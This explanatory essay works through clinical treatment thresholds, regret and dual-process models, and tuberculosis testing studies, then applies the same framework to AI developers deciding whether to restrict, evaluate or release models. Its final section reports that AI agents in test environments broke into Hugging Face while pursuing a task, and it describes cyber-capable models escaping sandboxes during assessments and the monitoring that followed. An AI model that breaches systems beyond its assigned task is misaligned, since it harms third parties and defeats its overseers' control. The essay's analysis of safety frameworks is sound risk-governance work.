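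In de Rooij and colleagues' table of the Xpert bounds from Boyles's survey, the test-treatment threshold for a stable patient with possible meningitis is 0.7 percent. This must be a mistake, since the same row gives a treatment threshold of 51.4 percent and a testing threshold of 2.2 percent. The test accuracy implied by the other rows would put the test-treatment threshold at about 90 percent.

Clinicians may act differently with real patients than their answers suggest. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) discusses 90 Ugandan patients with HIV who started treatment for tuberculosis. Only 18 had a positive Xpert result, while 22 had a negative one and 50 had not taken the test, although it was available.

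Decroo and colleagues estimate that 17 percent of such patients have tuberculosis. If the test is as accurate as Boyles's figures imply, a negative result lowers that to about 2.4 percent. A clinician who still treats the average patient therefore has a threshold as low as the calculated ones. But the 22 patients may have had much clearer symptoms than average. Records of treated patients can't show whether this is so, because they leave out the patients the clinicians decided not to treat.

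### Agreeing on a threshold in a group

Jacobs and colleagues tried a fourth method with seven groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors. Each group listed the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act when necessary, and reworded them so that none overlapped. The students rated how important each harm was, discussed the ratings and then divided 100 points among the harms. The share of points given to the harms of needless action is the threshold, because it equals H/(H + B).

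Four groups set thresholds between 50 and 53 percent for giving a patient with tuberculosis the longer, more toxic treatment for drug-resistant disease. One of them had initially set 61 percent but lowered it to 52 percent after repeating the weighing. Two groups set thresholds of 24 and 42 percent for switching a patient to second-line HIV drugs. The last group set a threshold of 43 percent for isolating someone who might have COVID-19 early in the pandemic.

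The number of harms a group lists may affect its threshold. The HIV group with a threshold of 24 percent listed 4 harms of switching needlessly and 7 of failing to switch. The other group listed 7 and 6. If every harm had received the same number of points, the thresholds would have been 36 and 54 percent, a difference of 18 percentage points, which is almost the same as the actual difference. Two groups are too few to rule out coincidence, but Jacobs and colleagues also suspect that a facilitator who suggested more harms of switching would have raised the lower threshold.

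The discussions introduced other biases. Stories about real patients gave weight to harms such as stigma and lost income, while the spread of infection seemed abstract. Some students insisted on avoiding any risk of death, however small. Jacobs and colleagues stress that the points should reflect both how serious and how likely a harm is.

Where students also answered vignettes, the thresholds from the vignettes were lower, at 36 percent for drug-resistant tuberculosis and 24 percent for COVID-19. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the principle "first do no harm" may carry more weight in a group discussion. Vignettes have their own bias, since clinicians may give the answer that current guidelines recommend even if they disagree with it.

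### Values, misjudged probabilities and inconsistency

A clinician's threshold may differ from a calculated one because she values the outcomes differently, misjudges the probability of disease, or applies her own values inconsistently.

Misjudged probabilities are the easiest to identify, because researchers can tell clinicians the probability and see whether their decisions change. In the cough study, telling them changed about one decision in five. But misjudgement can't explain why thresholds for inpatients with possible tuberculosis ranged from 3.4 to 79.6 percent, because Boyles and colleagues set the probabilities themselves. The patient's condition changed what was at stake, and the thresholds moved in the direction the formula predicts.

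Differences in values and inconsistency are harder to separate, since any single threshold can be justified by some ratio of B to H. The specialists' recommendations in Boland and Lehmann's study did not follow calculated risk closely, averaging 0.40 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. This could mean that they treated similar patients differently, but a specialist who consistently gave more weight to eye pressure than the risk calculator does would also have a low score. Giving each clinician the same case twice would distinguish between these explanations.

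The tuberculosis studies come closest to testing whether clinicians' thresholds match their own estimates, because the same clinicians gave both a threshold and the estimates needed to calculate one. Including cost and regret in the calculation closed less than a fifth of the gap between the stated and calculated thresholds in Rwanda and slightly widened it in South Asia. Either the clinicians had other harms in mind or they did not combine their estimates correctly.

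The group experiments give some support to the idea of other harms. When students listed every harm they could think of, the calculated thresholds were higher than those from vignettes. The figures for tuberculosis may therefore be low because they account for few harms. This evidence is indirect, because the students were making a different decision.

De Rooij and colleagues therefore reject the claim that clinicians don't follow expected utility theory, and argue that clinicians' thresholds might match the calculated ones if the calculation included every harm. That is plausible, but an unlimited list of harms could justify any threshold. So far, the gap is mainly evidence against the figures researchers put into the formula. The evidence against clinicians is stronger on their probability estimates, which were too high for both pneumonia and influenza.

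Researchers could test this by showing each clinician her stated threshold next to the one calculated from her own estimates and asking which she would change. If she named a harm that the calculation had missed, and its size accounted for the difference, her values would explain the gap. If she couldn't name one and lowered her stated threshold, she would have been applying her values inconsistently.

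## Thresholds based on regret and on dual-process psychology

Clinicians' thresholds differ from the calculated ones, possibly because clinicians want to avoid regretting their decisions. Several researchers have added regret to the threshold model, and some have also added intuition that does not depend on probability. Whether regret changes the threshold depends on how the model defines regret.

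### Regret of omission and of commission

A physician feels regret of omission after failing to treat a patient who needed it, and regret of commission after treating one who did not. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) measure both as the utility of the outcome that the right action would have brought minus the utility of the actual outcome. Regret of omission is then B, regret of commission is H, and a correct decision brings no regret.

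The physician rates how much she would regret failing to give a treatment that, in retrospect, she should have given, and how much she would regret giving one she should not have given. Each rating has its own scale from 0, no regret, to 100, the most regret she could feel. Ratings of 60 and 30 mean that an omission is twice as bad as a commission, so her threshold is 30/(60 + 30), or 33 percent. For the sore throat, ratings of 90 and 10 would give the usual 10 percent.

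Analysts traditionally measure utilities with gambles, which take longer than rating scales, are harder to understand and can give biased answers. A single rating scale is easy to use but does not capture the trade-off between two errors. The paired scales are meant to capture that trade-off and still be easy to use. Their questions are deliberately broad so that the answers can cover death, pain, expense and anything else the physician has in mind.

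The scales are less suitable for finding very low thresholds. A physician who thought that missing tuberculosis was 36 times as bad as treating it needlessly would have to rate the first error 100 and the second about 3. If she rated the second 10 instead, her threshold would rise from 2.7 to 9 percent.

### When regret leaves the threshold unchanged

On this definition, the expected regret is (1 − *p*) × H for treating and *p* × B for withholding treatment. These are the same expected losses that gave the value of perfect information, and they are equal at the treatment threshold from expected utility theory.

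The two theories also agree when there are more than two states or actions. In each state, regret is the best available utility minus the utility of the chosen action. Averaged over the states, the best available utility is the same whatever the physician does, so the action with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected utility. Tsalatsanis and colleagues show that their definition reproduces Vickers and Elkin's formula for net benefit exactly.

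Regret can therefore change the threshold only if it is not proportional to the loss of utility, or if the physician's ratings differ from the values of B and H that researchers used. If only the ratings differ, expected utility theory can still describe her decisions with her own values in place of the researchers' values.

### Regret that grows faster than the loss

Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, consider regret that is not proportional to the loss. Their decision-maker compares each outcome with what the other action would have brought. She gains utility from rejoicing if she chose the better action and loses utility from regret if she chose the worse one. Her total utility is

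utility of the outcome + *k* × R(utility of the outcome − utility of the forgone outcome)

where *k* is her sensitivity to regret and R is an increasing function. If the patient has the disease, treating brings rejoicing of R(B) and withholding brings regret of R(−B). The difference, G(B) = R(B) − R(−B), adds to the benefit of treating. In the same way, G(H) adds to the harm, so

threshold = [H + *k* × G(H)] / [H + *k* × G(H) + B + *k* × G(B)]

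If R is a straight line, it increases B and H in the same proportion and leaves the threshold unchanged. If G grows more than proportionally, the larger of B and H gains more weight. Fujii and Osaki give an example with R(*x*) = *x*³, B = 0.45 and H = 0.2. The threshold is 31 percent when *k* is 0 and 20 percent when *k* is 3. Someone with cold symptoms and a 25 percent chance of a serious illness such as pneumonia would therefore see a doctor only if she were sensitive to regret. Even with unlimited sensitivity, the threshold would not fall below about 8 percent.

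Unlike the classic threshold, this one depends on the absolute sizes of B and H. If both were a tenth as large, raising *k* from 0 to 3 would lower the threshold only from 30.8 to 30.6 percent.

Regret of this kind lowers the threshold when the benefit exceeds the harm and raises it when the harm is greater. Fujii and Osaki suggest it might help explain why public health care costs more than governments forecast. It cannot explain why clinicians' stated thresholds for tuberculosis were far above the calculated ones, because it would lower the calculated thresholds further. Fujii and Osaki present no data from patients or clinicians, and they base the shape of R on earlier work about choices such as insurance and gambling.

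The model is also hard to extend to testing. Fujii and Osaki note that regret theory can produce circular preferences among three or more options. For example, a physician might prefer treating to testing, testing to sending the patient home, and sending the patient home to treating.

### Acceptable regret

Tsalatsanis and colleagues define acceptable regret as the share of the benefit (B) a physician is willing to forgo if withholding treatment proves wrong, or the share of the harm (H) she is willing to cause if treating proves wrong. If she would accept losing 5 percent of B, she can tolerate withholding treatment when the probability of disease (*p*) is 5 percent or less, because withholding has an expected regret of *p* × B. If she would accept causing 10 percent of H, she can tolerate treating when the probability is at least 90 percent.

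To find these shares, Tsalatsanis and colleagues ask the physician to imagine 100 patients with the same probability of disease as her own patient. In their example, 20 of 100 men have prostate cancer. One physician would tolerate failing to biopsy 1 of the 20, so his limit for omissions is 5 percent. Another would tolerate 40 unnecessary biopsies among the other 80 men, so he could accept ordering a biopsy at any probability above 50 percent.

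The range between the two limits resembles the middle zone, but a physician with limits of 5 and 90 percent is uneasy about both actions within that range whether or not a useful test exists. The limits also do not depend on the ratio of B to H, so she could tolerate withholding treatment from a patient with a 4 percent chance of tuberculosis, even though that is above the calculated treatment threshold of 2.7 percent.

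Tsalatsanis and colleagues also treat two strategies as equivalent if their expected regrets differ by no more than the acceptable amount. In one case, they set this amount at 0.01 and advise a physician with a threshold of 20 percent to biopsy nobody, although using a prediction model has slightly lower expected regret. A difference of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one fewer cancer per 100 men, a substantial loss for a busy clinic.

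Some people tolerate very little regret. The 2017 paper by Djulbegovic and colleagues reports that patients would accept a possibly mistaken hospice referral only if their chance of dying within six months exceeded 96 percent. In the formula, they would accept only 4 percent of the harm of a needless referral. The paper suggests this may explain why doctors typically refer patients less than a week before they die.

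### The dual-process formula

According to dual-process theory in psychology, people think in two ways, one fast, intuitive and emotional, the other slow and analytical. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2012) combines this theory with regret by adapting a model by Mukherjee. In the adapted model, each action has an analytical value and an intuitive value, and the physician chooses the action with the higher weighted average of the two.

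The analytical value is the ordinary expected utility, using the benefit B2 and harm H2 from published evidence. The intuitive value is the regret the physician anticipates, using the benefit B1 and harm H1 that she feels. Intuition registers only that the disease is possible, so the model gives disease and no disease an equal weight of one half. The intuitive value is therefore −H1/2 for treating and −B1/2 for withholding. If *g* is the weight of intuition, the two actions are equally good when

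(1 − *g*) × [*p* × B2 − (1 − *p*) × H2] = *g* × (H1 − B1)/2

Solving for *p* gives

dual-process threshold = H2/(H2 + B2) × [1 + *g*/(2(1 − *g*)) × (H1 − B1)/H2]

For the sore throat, B2 = 9 and H2 = 1, so the expected-utility threshold is 10 percent. Suppose a physician gives intuition a weight of 0.5 and feels a harm of 3 and a benefit of 1. The bracket is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so her threshold doubles to 20 percent. The table shows the threshold for other weights, and for a physician who feels the opposite.

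| Weight of intuition | Felt harm 3, felt benefit 1 | Felt harm 1, felt benefit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 50% | Treat everyone |
| 0.9 | 100% | Treat everyone |

The formula has some odd consequences. If a physician's feelings match the evidence exactly, with a felt benefit of 9 and a felt harm of 1, a weight of only 0.2 on intuition lowers her threshold to zero. This is because she intuitively responds to a 1 percent chance of infection as if it were 50 percent. If she feels that the two errors are equally bad, her threshold stays at 10 percent whatever weight intuition has, although a threshold based on her regrets alone would be 50 percent.

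Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the formula to anticoagulants for a suspected pulmonary embolism. In their worst case, treatment saves 17.5 lives per 100 patients with an embolism and causes life-threatening bleeding in 5 per 100, so the expected-utility threshold is a 22 percent probability of embolism. They report that most experts recommend treating only above 95 percent. A physician whose last patient bled badly might feel that the harm exceeds the benefit by 10 percentage points. If her intuition has a weight of 0.77, her threshold rises to 97 percent.

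Nobody measured that weight, and the threshold depends heavily on it. With a weight of 0.5 the threshold would be 44 percent, and with 0.78 she would never treat. The example therefore shows that the formula can produce the experts' threshold, but it is no evidence that experts reach it this way. Djulbegovic and colleagues call the formula a semi-quantitative or qualitative description, because intuition does not involve exact calculation.

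Their other example is a stem cell transplant for leukaemia, which has an expected-utility threshold of 57 percent. A physician who feels that the transplant is twice as dangerous as the studies found will never recommend it if the weight on intuition is above 0.55. One who feels that it is half as dangerous will recommend it to every patient if the weight is above 0.89.

### Why pure intuition has no use for a test

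If intuition has a weight of 1, the probability of disease doesn't affect the decision to treat. The physician treats everyone if she feels that treatment does more good than harm, and no one if she feels that it does more harm. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) shows that she also gains nothing from a test.

Judging by intuition, this physician ignores the test's accuracy, and with it the test's ability to direct treatment towards the patients who need it. She values testing as an even chance of treating or withholding, minus the burden she feels from the test. With a felt harm of 3 and a felt benefit of 1, treating is worth −1.5, withholding is worth −0.5, and testing is worth −1 minus that burden. An average can never exceed the better of two values, so testing is never the best choice by her valuation.

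A physician who gives intuition less weight can still have a middle zone. With a weight of 0.5, the same felt harm and benefit, and a felt burden of 0.05, the zone for the throat swab runs from 8.5 to 72 percent, compared with 1.8 to 47 percent under expected utility. A test's accuracy affects where these thresholds are, but not whether feelings raise or lower them. Tsalatsanis and colleagues claim that accuracy does not affect the thresholds and that doctors therefore need not worry about false positives, but this contradicts their own formulas.

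They illustrate the model with a 66-year-old man who may have prostate cancer. His doctor can wait, order a biopsy, or remove the prostate without one. Counting only deaths, they put the benefit of surgery at up to 10 percentage points, its harm at 0.4 and the harm of the biopsy at 0.09. For a biopsy with a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 94 percent, they report expected-utility thresholds of 0 percent for ordering the biopsy and 21 percent for immediate surgery. They say no physician or patient would agree to these thresholds.

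The reported thresholds are correct only if the biopsy does no harm. Including its harm changes them to 1.3 and 16 percent. Tsalatsanis and colleagues then count erectile dysfunction, which affects 37 percent of patients, as the harm of surgery instead of death, and report thresholds of 21 and 49 percent. The standard formulas give 21 and 96 percent.

That calculation also treats erectile dysfunction as equal in harm to death, because it measures the benefit in lives saved. If a patient considered it a tenth as bad as death, the total harm of surgery would be 4.1 units, and the biopsy would be worthwhile at probabilities from 3.8 to 72 percent. Ordinary expected utility theory can therefore avoid the low surgery threshold by including an outcome that matters to patients, without appealing to intuition.

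In the dual-process version, the thresholds depend on the decision-maker's feelings. If he feels that surgery's harm is eight times its benefit and that a biopsy is harmless, he accepts a biopsy above a probability of 40 percent and surgery above 90 percent. Tsalatsanis and colleagues consider this closer to a US guideline, from which they infer a biopsy threshold of 48 percent. If he feels that surgery's benefit is eight times its harm, he accepts a biopsy at any probability and surgery above 60 percent. Because these feelings are hypothetical, the example shows only how much decisions could vary.

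If he also feels that the biopsy is harmful, the surgery threshold can fall below the biopsy threshold. The standard expected utility formulas give the same result whenever a test's burden is too great to leave a middle zone where testing is best, although Tsalatsanis and colleagues say that the theory rules that result out.

### The 2014 experiment

*How do physicians decide to treat* compared the models with the decisions of 41 participants, 39 of whom were practising physicians. Each participant considered three cases of possible pulmonary embolism and three of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The three cases for each disease had low, intermediate and high ratios of benefit to harm.

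The researchers gave participants evidence on benefits and harms and told them the probability above which expected utility theory recommended treatment. They set the probability of embolism at 50 percent but only described the risk that the leukaemia would return. Participants rated their regret on the paired scales. The table shows how many chose treatment and how many decisions agreed with each model.

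| Case | Chose treatment | Expected utility | Regret | Dual-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, low ratio | 16 | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Embolism, intermediate ratio | 40 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Embolism, high ratio | 41 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Leukaemia, low ratio | 8 | 8 | 25 | 40 |
| Leukaemia, intermediate ratio | 27 | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Leukaemia, high ratio | 36 | 36 | 23 | 33 |
| Total (of 246) | 168 | 168 | 187 | 208 |

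More participants chose treatment when the ratio was higher, as any threshold model predicts. The dual-process model agreed with 85 percent of decisions, the regret model with 76 percent and expected utility with 68 percent. The odds of agreement for the dual-process model were 2.61 times those for expected utility (95 percent confidence interval 1.67 to 4.08) and 1.75 times those for the regret model (1.11 to 2.77). The paper swaps these two odds ratios in its abstract and results section, but the confidence intervals and the counts in the table show which is which. The regret model's advantage over expected utility was borderline, with an odds ratio of 1.49 (1.00 to 2.23).

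The first two columns are identical because expected utility theory recommended treatment in all six cases, so every refusal counted against it. The dual-process model's lead of 40 decisions depends heavily on the leukaemia case with a low ratio, where it led by 32. Participants had to infer the probability of relapse in that case, and 25 of the 41 had never treated the disease. Expected utility theory matched more decisions than the dual-process model in both cases with a high ratio.

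Another problem is that the expected-utility model used published figures for benefit and harm, while the other two relied partly or entirely on ratings from the people whose decisions they were meant to predict. A participant who was reluctant to treat a patient may have rated needless treatment as more regrettable for that reason. The regret model is also mathematically the same as expected utility with the participants' own values, so it may have performed better only because participants valued the outcomes differently from the researchers.

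The paper argues that the physicians who refused were rejecting expected utility theory itself rather than making arithmetic errors, since 29 participants said they knew the principles of decision analysis. But the physicians could have accepted the theory and rejected the figures.

The researchers did not measure the weight of intuition separately either, but calculated it as the gap between the expected-utility and regret thresholds, divided by the expected-utility threshold and capped at 1. If the expected-utility threshold is 10 percent, anyone with a regret threshold of 20 percent or more counts as wholly intuitive, even if they have thought carefully about why they want more certainty.

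Some separate evidence links regret and intuition. A review, *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care*, lists a study of 221 US physicians in which those with more regret tended to think less analytically. This doesn't show that intuition changed their thresholds. A better test of the dual-process model would measure each physician's reliance on intuition independently, and use their ratings on one set of cases to predict their decisions on another. It would also need more participants, since the 2014 study's sample was, according to the paper, too small to establish the model's advantage in each case.

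### Do the models say what physicians ought to do?

Djulbegovic and colleagues presented the 2012 model mainly as a description of how physicians decide, but they also suggested that intuition could correct the very low thresholds of expected utility theory, which they feared would cause an explosion of wasteful care. The 2014 paper likewise suggests that physicians might use regret as a guide when feelings about the outcomes are especially important.

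Intuition and anticipated regret can help a physician decide on treatment. Studies report averages, and a physician may sense that an older patient with several illnesses is more likely to bleed than the patients in a trial. Anticipating regret can also make her consider each possible mistake more carefully. The 2017 paper adds that people would have no goals without emotions, and so no basis for rational choice. It also argues that no single theory of rationality suits every clinical situation.

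Expected utility theory can accommodate much of this, since a higher risk of bleeding and the distress of a patient who would regret a needless operation both increase H. The dual-process formula also gives weight to a reaction that ignores how probable the disease is. The 2017 paper describes physicians who had lost a patient while monitoring a small abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, and then operated sooner on later patients, even when this contradicted guidelines. A model that includes intuition may describe their behaviour well, but the earlier death did not make surgery any better for the later patients.

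Intuition is also an unreliable remedy for overtreatment, because it can lower a threshold as easily as raise it. Adding the cost of needless care to H, as in the earlier tuberculosis example, is more direct. The 2017 paper recommends using whichever theory of rationality best fits the context, but physicians could justify almost any decision this way unless they have a rule for choosing a theory before they know which decision it supports.

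Whether regret is a good guide also depends on whose regret it is. Tsalatsanis and colleagues recognise that patients, their representatives and physicians can all feel regret, but their 2010 paper has the physician answer the questions. A physician's regret may partly reflect fear of blame, whereas a patient's regret is one of the consequences of treatment for the patient. So if the paired scales are to guide treatment, the patient should answer them.

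## Restricting, evaluating further and releasing AI systems

A patient can say how much she would regret a treatment decision because she lives with the result. Most people whom a dangerous AI system could harm have no part in the decision to release it. The developer chooses whether to restrict the system, evaluate it further or release it, and these options correspond to the physician's three choices.

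### The medical terms applied to AI

The developer first has to name a specific danger, which takes the place of the disease. "Dangerous" is too vague, as "ill" would be in medicine, because each danger needs its own evaluation and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on hazardous capabilities, tracks three kinds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each must present a plausible route to severe harm, which the policy defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The terms then correspond as follows.

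| Medicine | AI system |
|---|---|
| Probability of disease (*p*) | Probability that the system has the specified danger |
| Treat | Restrict |
| Net benefit of treating (B) | Harm averted by restricting a dangerous system |
| Net harm of treating (H) | Benefit forgone by restricting a harmless system |
| Test cost (*h*) | Staff, computing and risk that the evaluation takes up |
| Sensitivity | Probability that the evaluation flags a dangerous system |
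| Specificity | Probability that it clears a harmless one |

If B = 9 and H = 1, as in the sore throat example, a developer that can't evaluate further should restrict any system with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

B includes only harm that would not happen without this system. If attackers who can't use it could do half the damage with a rival's, B falls to 4.5 and the threshold rises to 18 percent. Each release therefore weakens the case for restricting the next similar system. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's framework accounts for this through "marginal risk", and they fear a race to the bottom in safety standards.

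H includes losses to other people as well as the developer's lost revenue. For example, a system that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them, so restricting it can leave some computers less secure.

### When evaluation delays the release

A swab costs the same whether or not the patient is infected. When a developer holds a system back during an evaluation, however, the delay causes a loss, *d*, only if the system is harmless, because users then wait for a product they could safely have had. There is no such loss with a dangerous system, since nobody should have had it.

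Let immediate release count as zero. Restricting is worth *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × H, as before. Evaluating first, and then restricting only the systems that the evaluation flags, is worth

*p* × Se × B − (1 − *p*) × [(1 − Sp) × H + *d*]

Setting this equal to zero gives the lower bound, and setting it equal to the value of restricting gives the upper one:

lower bound = [(1 − Sp) × H + *d*] / [(1 − Sp) × H + *d* + Se × B]

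upper bound = [Sp × H − *d*] / [Sp × H − *d* + (1 − Se) × B]

For an evaluation with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a delay that adds a loss of 0.3 only when the system is safe, the bounds are 0.4/8.5, or 4.7 percent, and 0.6/1.5, or 40 percent. If the 0.3 applied to every system, as an ordinary test cost does, the bounds would be 4.9 and 33 percent. The upper bound changes more because many of the systems near it are dangerous, and delaying those adds no loss. Adding the usual test cost of 0.05 to the delay loss narrows the zone to between 5.3 and 37 percent.

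For a harmless system that the evaluation wrongly flags, the formulas include the losses from both the delay and the restriction. If H already includes the benefit lost during the evaluation, *d* should apply only to systems that pass, and the bounds become 4.4 and 41 percent.

The next table shows how the zone changes with the cost of delay and with the harm at stake.

| Harm averted (B) | Cost of delay (*d*) | Lower bound | Threshold without evaluation | Upper bound |
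|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1.2% | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.3 | 4.7% | 10% | 40% |
| 9 | 0.6 | 8.0% | 10% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 1% | 5.7% |

A middle zone exists only if *d* is below (Se + Sp − 1) × H, which is 0.8 here. This condition does not depend on B, so however severe the danger, an evaluation this accurate is not worth waiting for if the wait would lose more than 80 percent of a harmless system's benefit. With B = 99, the zone ends at 5.7 percent, so if a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the developer should restrict it without waiting for the evaluation.

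The developer could also release the system and evaluate it in use. This avoids delaying a harmless system, but a dangerous one does harm until the developer withdraws it. Suppose that harm is 4 of the 9 units. The developer should release the system without further evaluation if the probability that it is dangerous is below 2.2 percent, evaluate it in use from 2.2 to 7.7 percent, hold it back for evaluation from 7.7 to 40 percent, and restrict it above that. The two middle ranges resemble the health agency's choice between approval with research and use only in research.

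### Where the analogy breaks down

Developers can limit access to a system in many ways without withholding it entirely. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted cybersecurity defenders first, and that Anthropic rebuilt its own programme for such users around three tiers of access. Each level of access has its own balance of harm and benefit, like the milder antibiotic in the earlier example.

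Suppose safeguards on a widely available system would prevent 80 percent of the harm but lose 20 percent of the benefit. If the developer can't evaluate further, releasing with safeguards is best when the probability of harm is between 2.7 and 31 percent. If it can hold the system back for the evaluation described above, safeguards are best from 2.7 to 18 percent and evaluation is best from 18 to 40 percent. A good intermediate option is therefore better than evaluation over much of the range in which evaluation would otherwise be worthwhile.

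Some releases are also harder to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but once the company publishes the model's parameters, known as weights, anyone can keep a copy. If a developer could withdraw a dangerous system after it had done a tenth of its harm, restricting it beforehand would avert only 0.9 units of harm, and the threshold would be 53 percent. For published weights, the threshold would stay at 10 percent. Anterola and colleagues also note that users can retrain open models and remove their safety layers, which may increase the harm.

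A system can do harm even when only its developer has access to it. Riley describes how, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. Unlike the swab, an AI evaluation can cause the damage it is meant to prevent. If evaluating a dangerous system did 0.5 units of harm, the upper bound would fall from 40 to 30 percent. Above 30 percent, the developer should stop using the system internally as well.

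Internal use also produces evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. Employees saw failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, then restored it after building new evaluations and adding monitoring. A rule against internal use before the evaluations were complete would have prevented the company from discovering these failures through use.

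A patient receives most of the benefit and harm of her own treatment, whereas an AI developer earns the revenue from a release and the public bears most of the risk. If a developer suffered only 1 of the 9 units of harm but received all the benefit, its threshold would be 50 percent rather than 10 percent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety.

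The hardest term to estimate is *p*, because a developer has only a handful of earlier systems from which to learn frequencies. Each was less capable than the new one, and none may have caused the severe harm in question. A physician's errors also tend to average out over thousands of patients, whereas Koessler and colleagues expect that a small number of decisions by a few companies could account for much of the risk from AI.

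### Thresholds of capability and thresholds of risk

Developers have not published probabilities of this kind as their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds capability thresholds in nine policies. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and the company must add safeguards once a system has that ability.

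Koessler and colleagues contrast these with risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be and are used in other industries. The US aviation regulator requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

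The nuclear bounds create three zones based on the size of the risk, and more evidence will not necessarily move a plant out of the middle one. The physician's middle zone, by contrast, exists because a test might change what she does.

According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk threshold makes clear how much danger society accepts, makes it harder to adjust that level to suit a favoured product, and doesn't commit a company to safety measures that may become outdated. But using one requires estimating risk, which is harder than measuring capabilities, and risk estimates for AI are highly unreliable. A company could also meet the threshold by producing an artificially low estimate.

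The three researchers therefore recommend using risk and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models how a system could lead to harm and sets the capability threshold at the point where the risk would become too high. Day-to-day decisions depend mainly on that capability threshold. The amount of computing used in training is known early but is a poor guide to risk, so the researchers suggest using it only as a first filter.

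Neither kind is a treatment threshold in Pauker and Kassirer's sense. Koessler and colleagues explain that a risk threshold normally refers only to harm, and that benefits matter in choosing the acceptable level. In the running example, a system at the 10 percent threshold has an expected harm of 0.9 units. A regulator could set the limit at 0.9, but that limit would suit only systems whose restriction forgoes 1 unit of benefit. If restricting a more useful system forwent 3 units (H = 3), the treatment threshold would be 25 percent and the matching limit 2.25 units.

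Anterola and colleagues tried to translate companies' capability thresholds into expected harm. For each kind of attack,

expected annual harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to an AI system is the difference between this figure with and without the system, added up over all kinds of attack. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the total is $20 million. If an AI system raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the total would be $45 million, so the system would add $25 million in harm.

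The method then multiplies the result by a number that depends on how the system is released. The number is 1 for public access to a model on the company's computers, less than 1 for access limited to approved users, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. If the number for approved users were 0.1, the system in the example would add an estimated $2.5 million of harm. A threshold based on capability alone ignores these differences in access.

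The method depends on poorly measured inputs. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion for the annual global damage from cybercrime, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their model's parameter values, including success probabilities and the values for release conditions, as their own illustrative priors. They found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons. They say the calculation can inform where to set thresholds but does not determine release decisions.

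Their comparison of cyber thresholds shows why some translation is needed:

- Google DeepMind's threshold refers to an outcome, additional expected harm "at severe scale".
- OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A system could reach High without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.
- Anthropic had no cyber threshold in its policy of February 2026. An earlier version had said that the exact threshold was not yet clear.

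Two companies with the same model and the same evaluation results could therefore reach different decisions without either breaking its own rules.

### GPT-6 Astra from suspicion to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of a developer moving between the three choices. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

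The framework requires safeguards against misuse before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. At the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and experts' views. Earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI continued to evaluate Astra, but paused internal work on it that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI therefore combined two of the three choices by restricting the riskiest uses while it gathered evidence.

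OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same day that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. This cost applies to both harmless and dangerous models, so it belongs in *h* rather than *d*.

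OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI so built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

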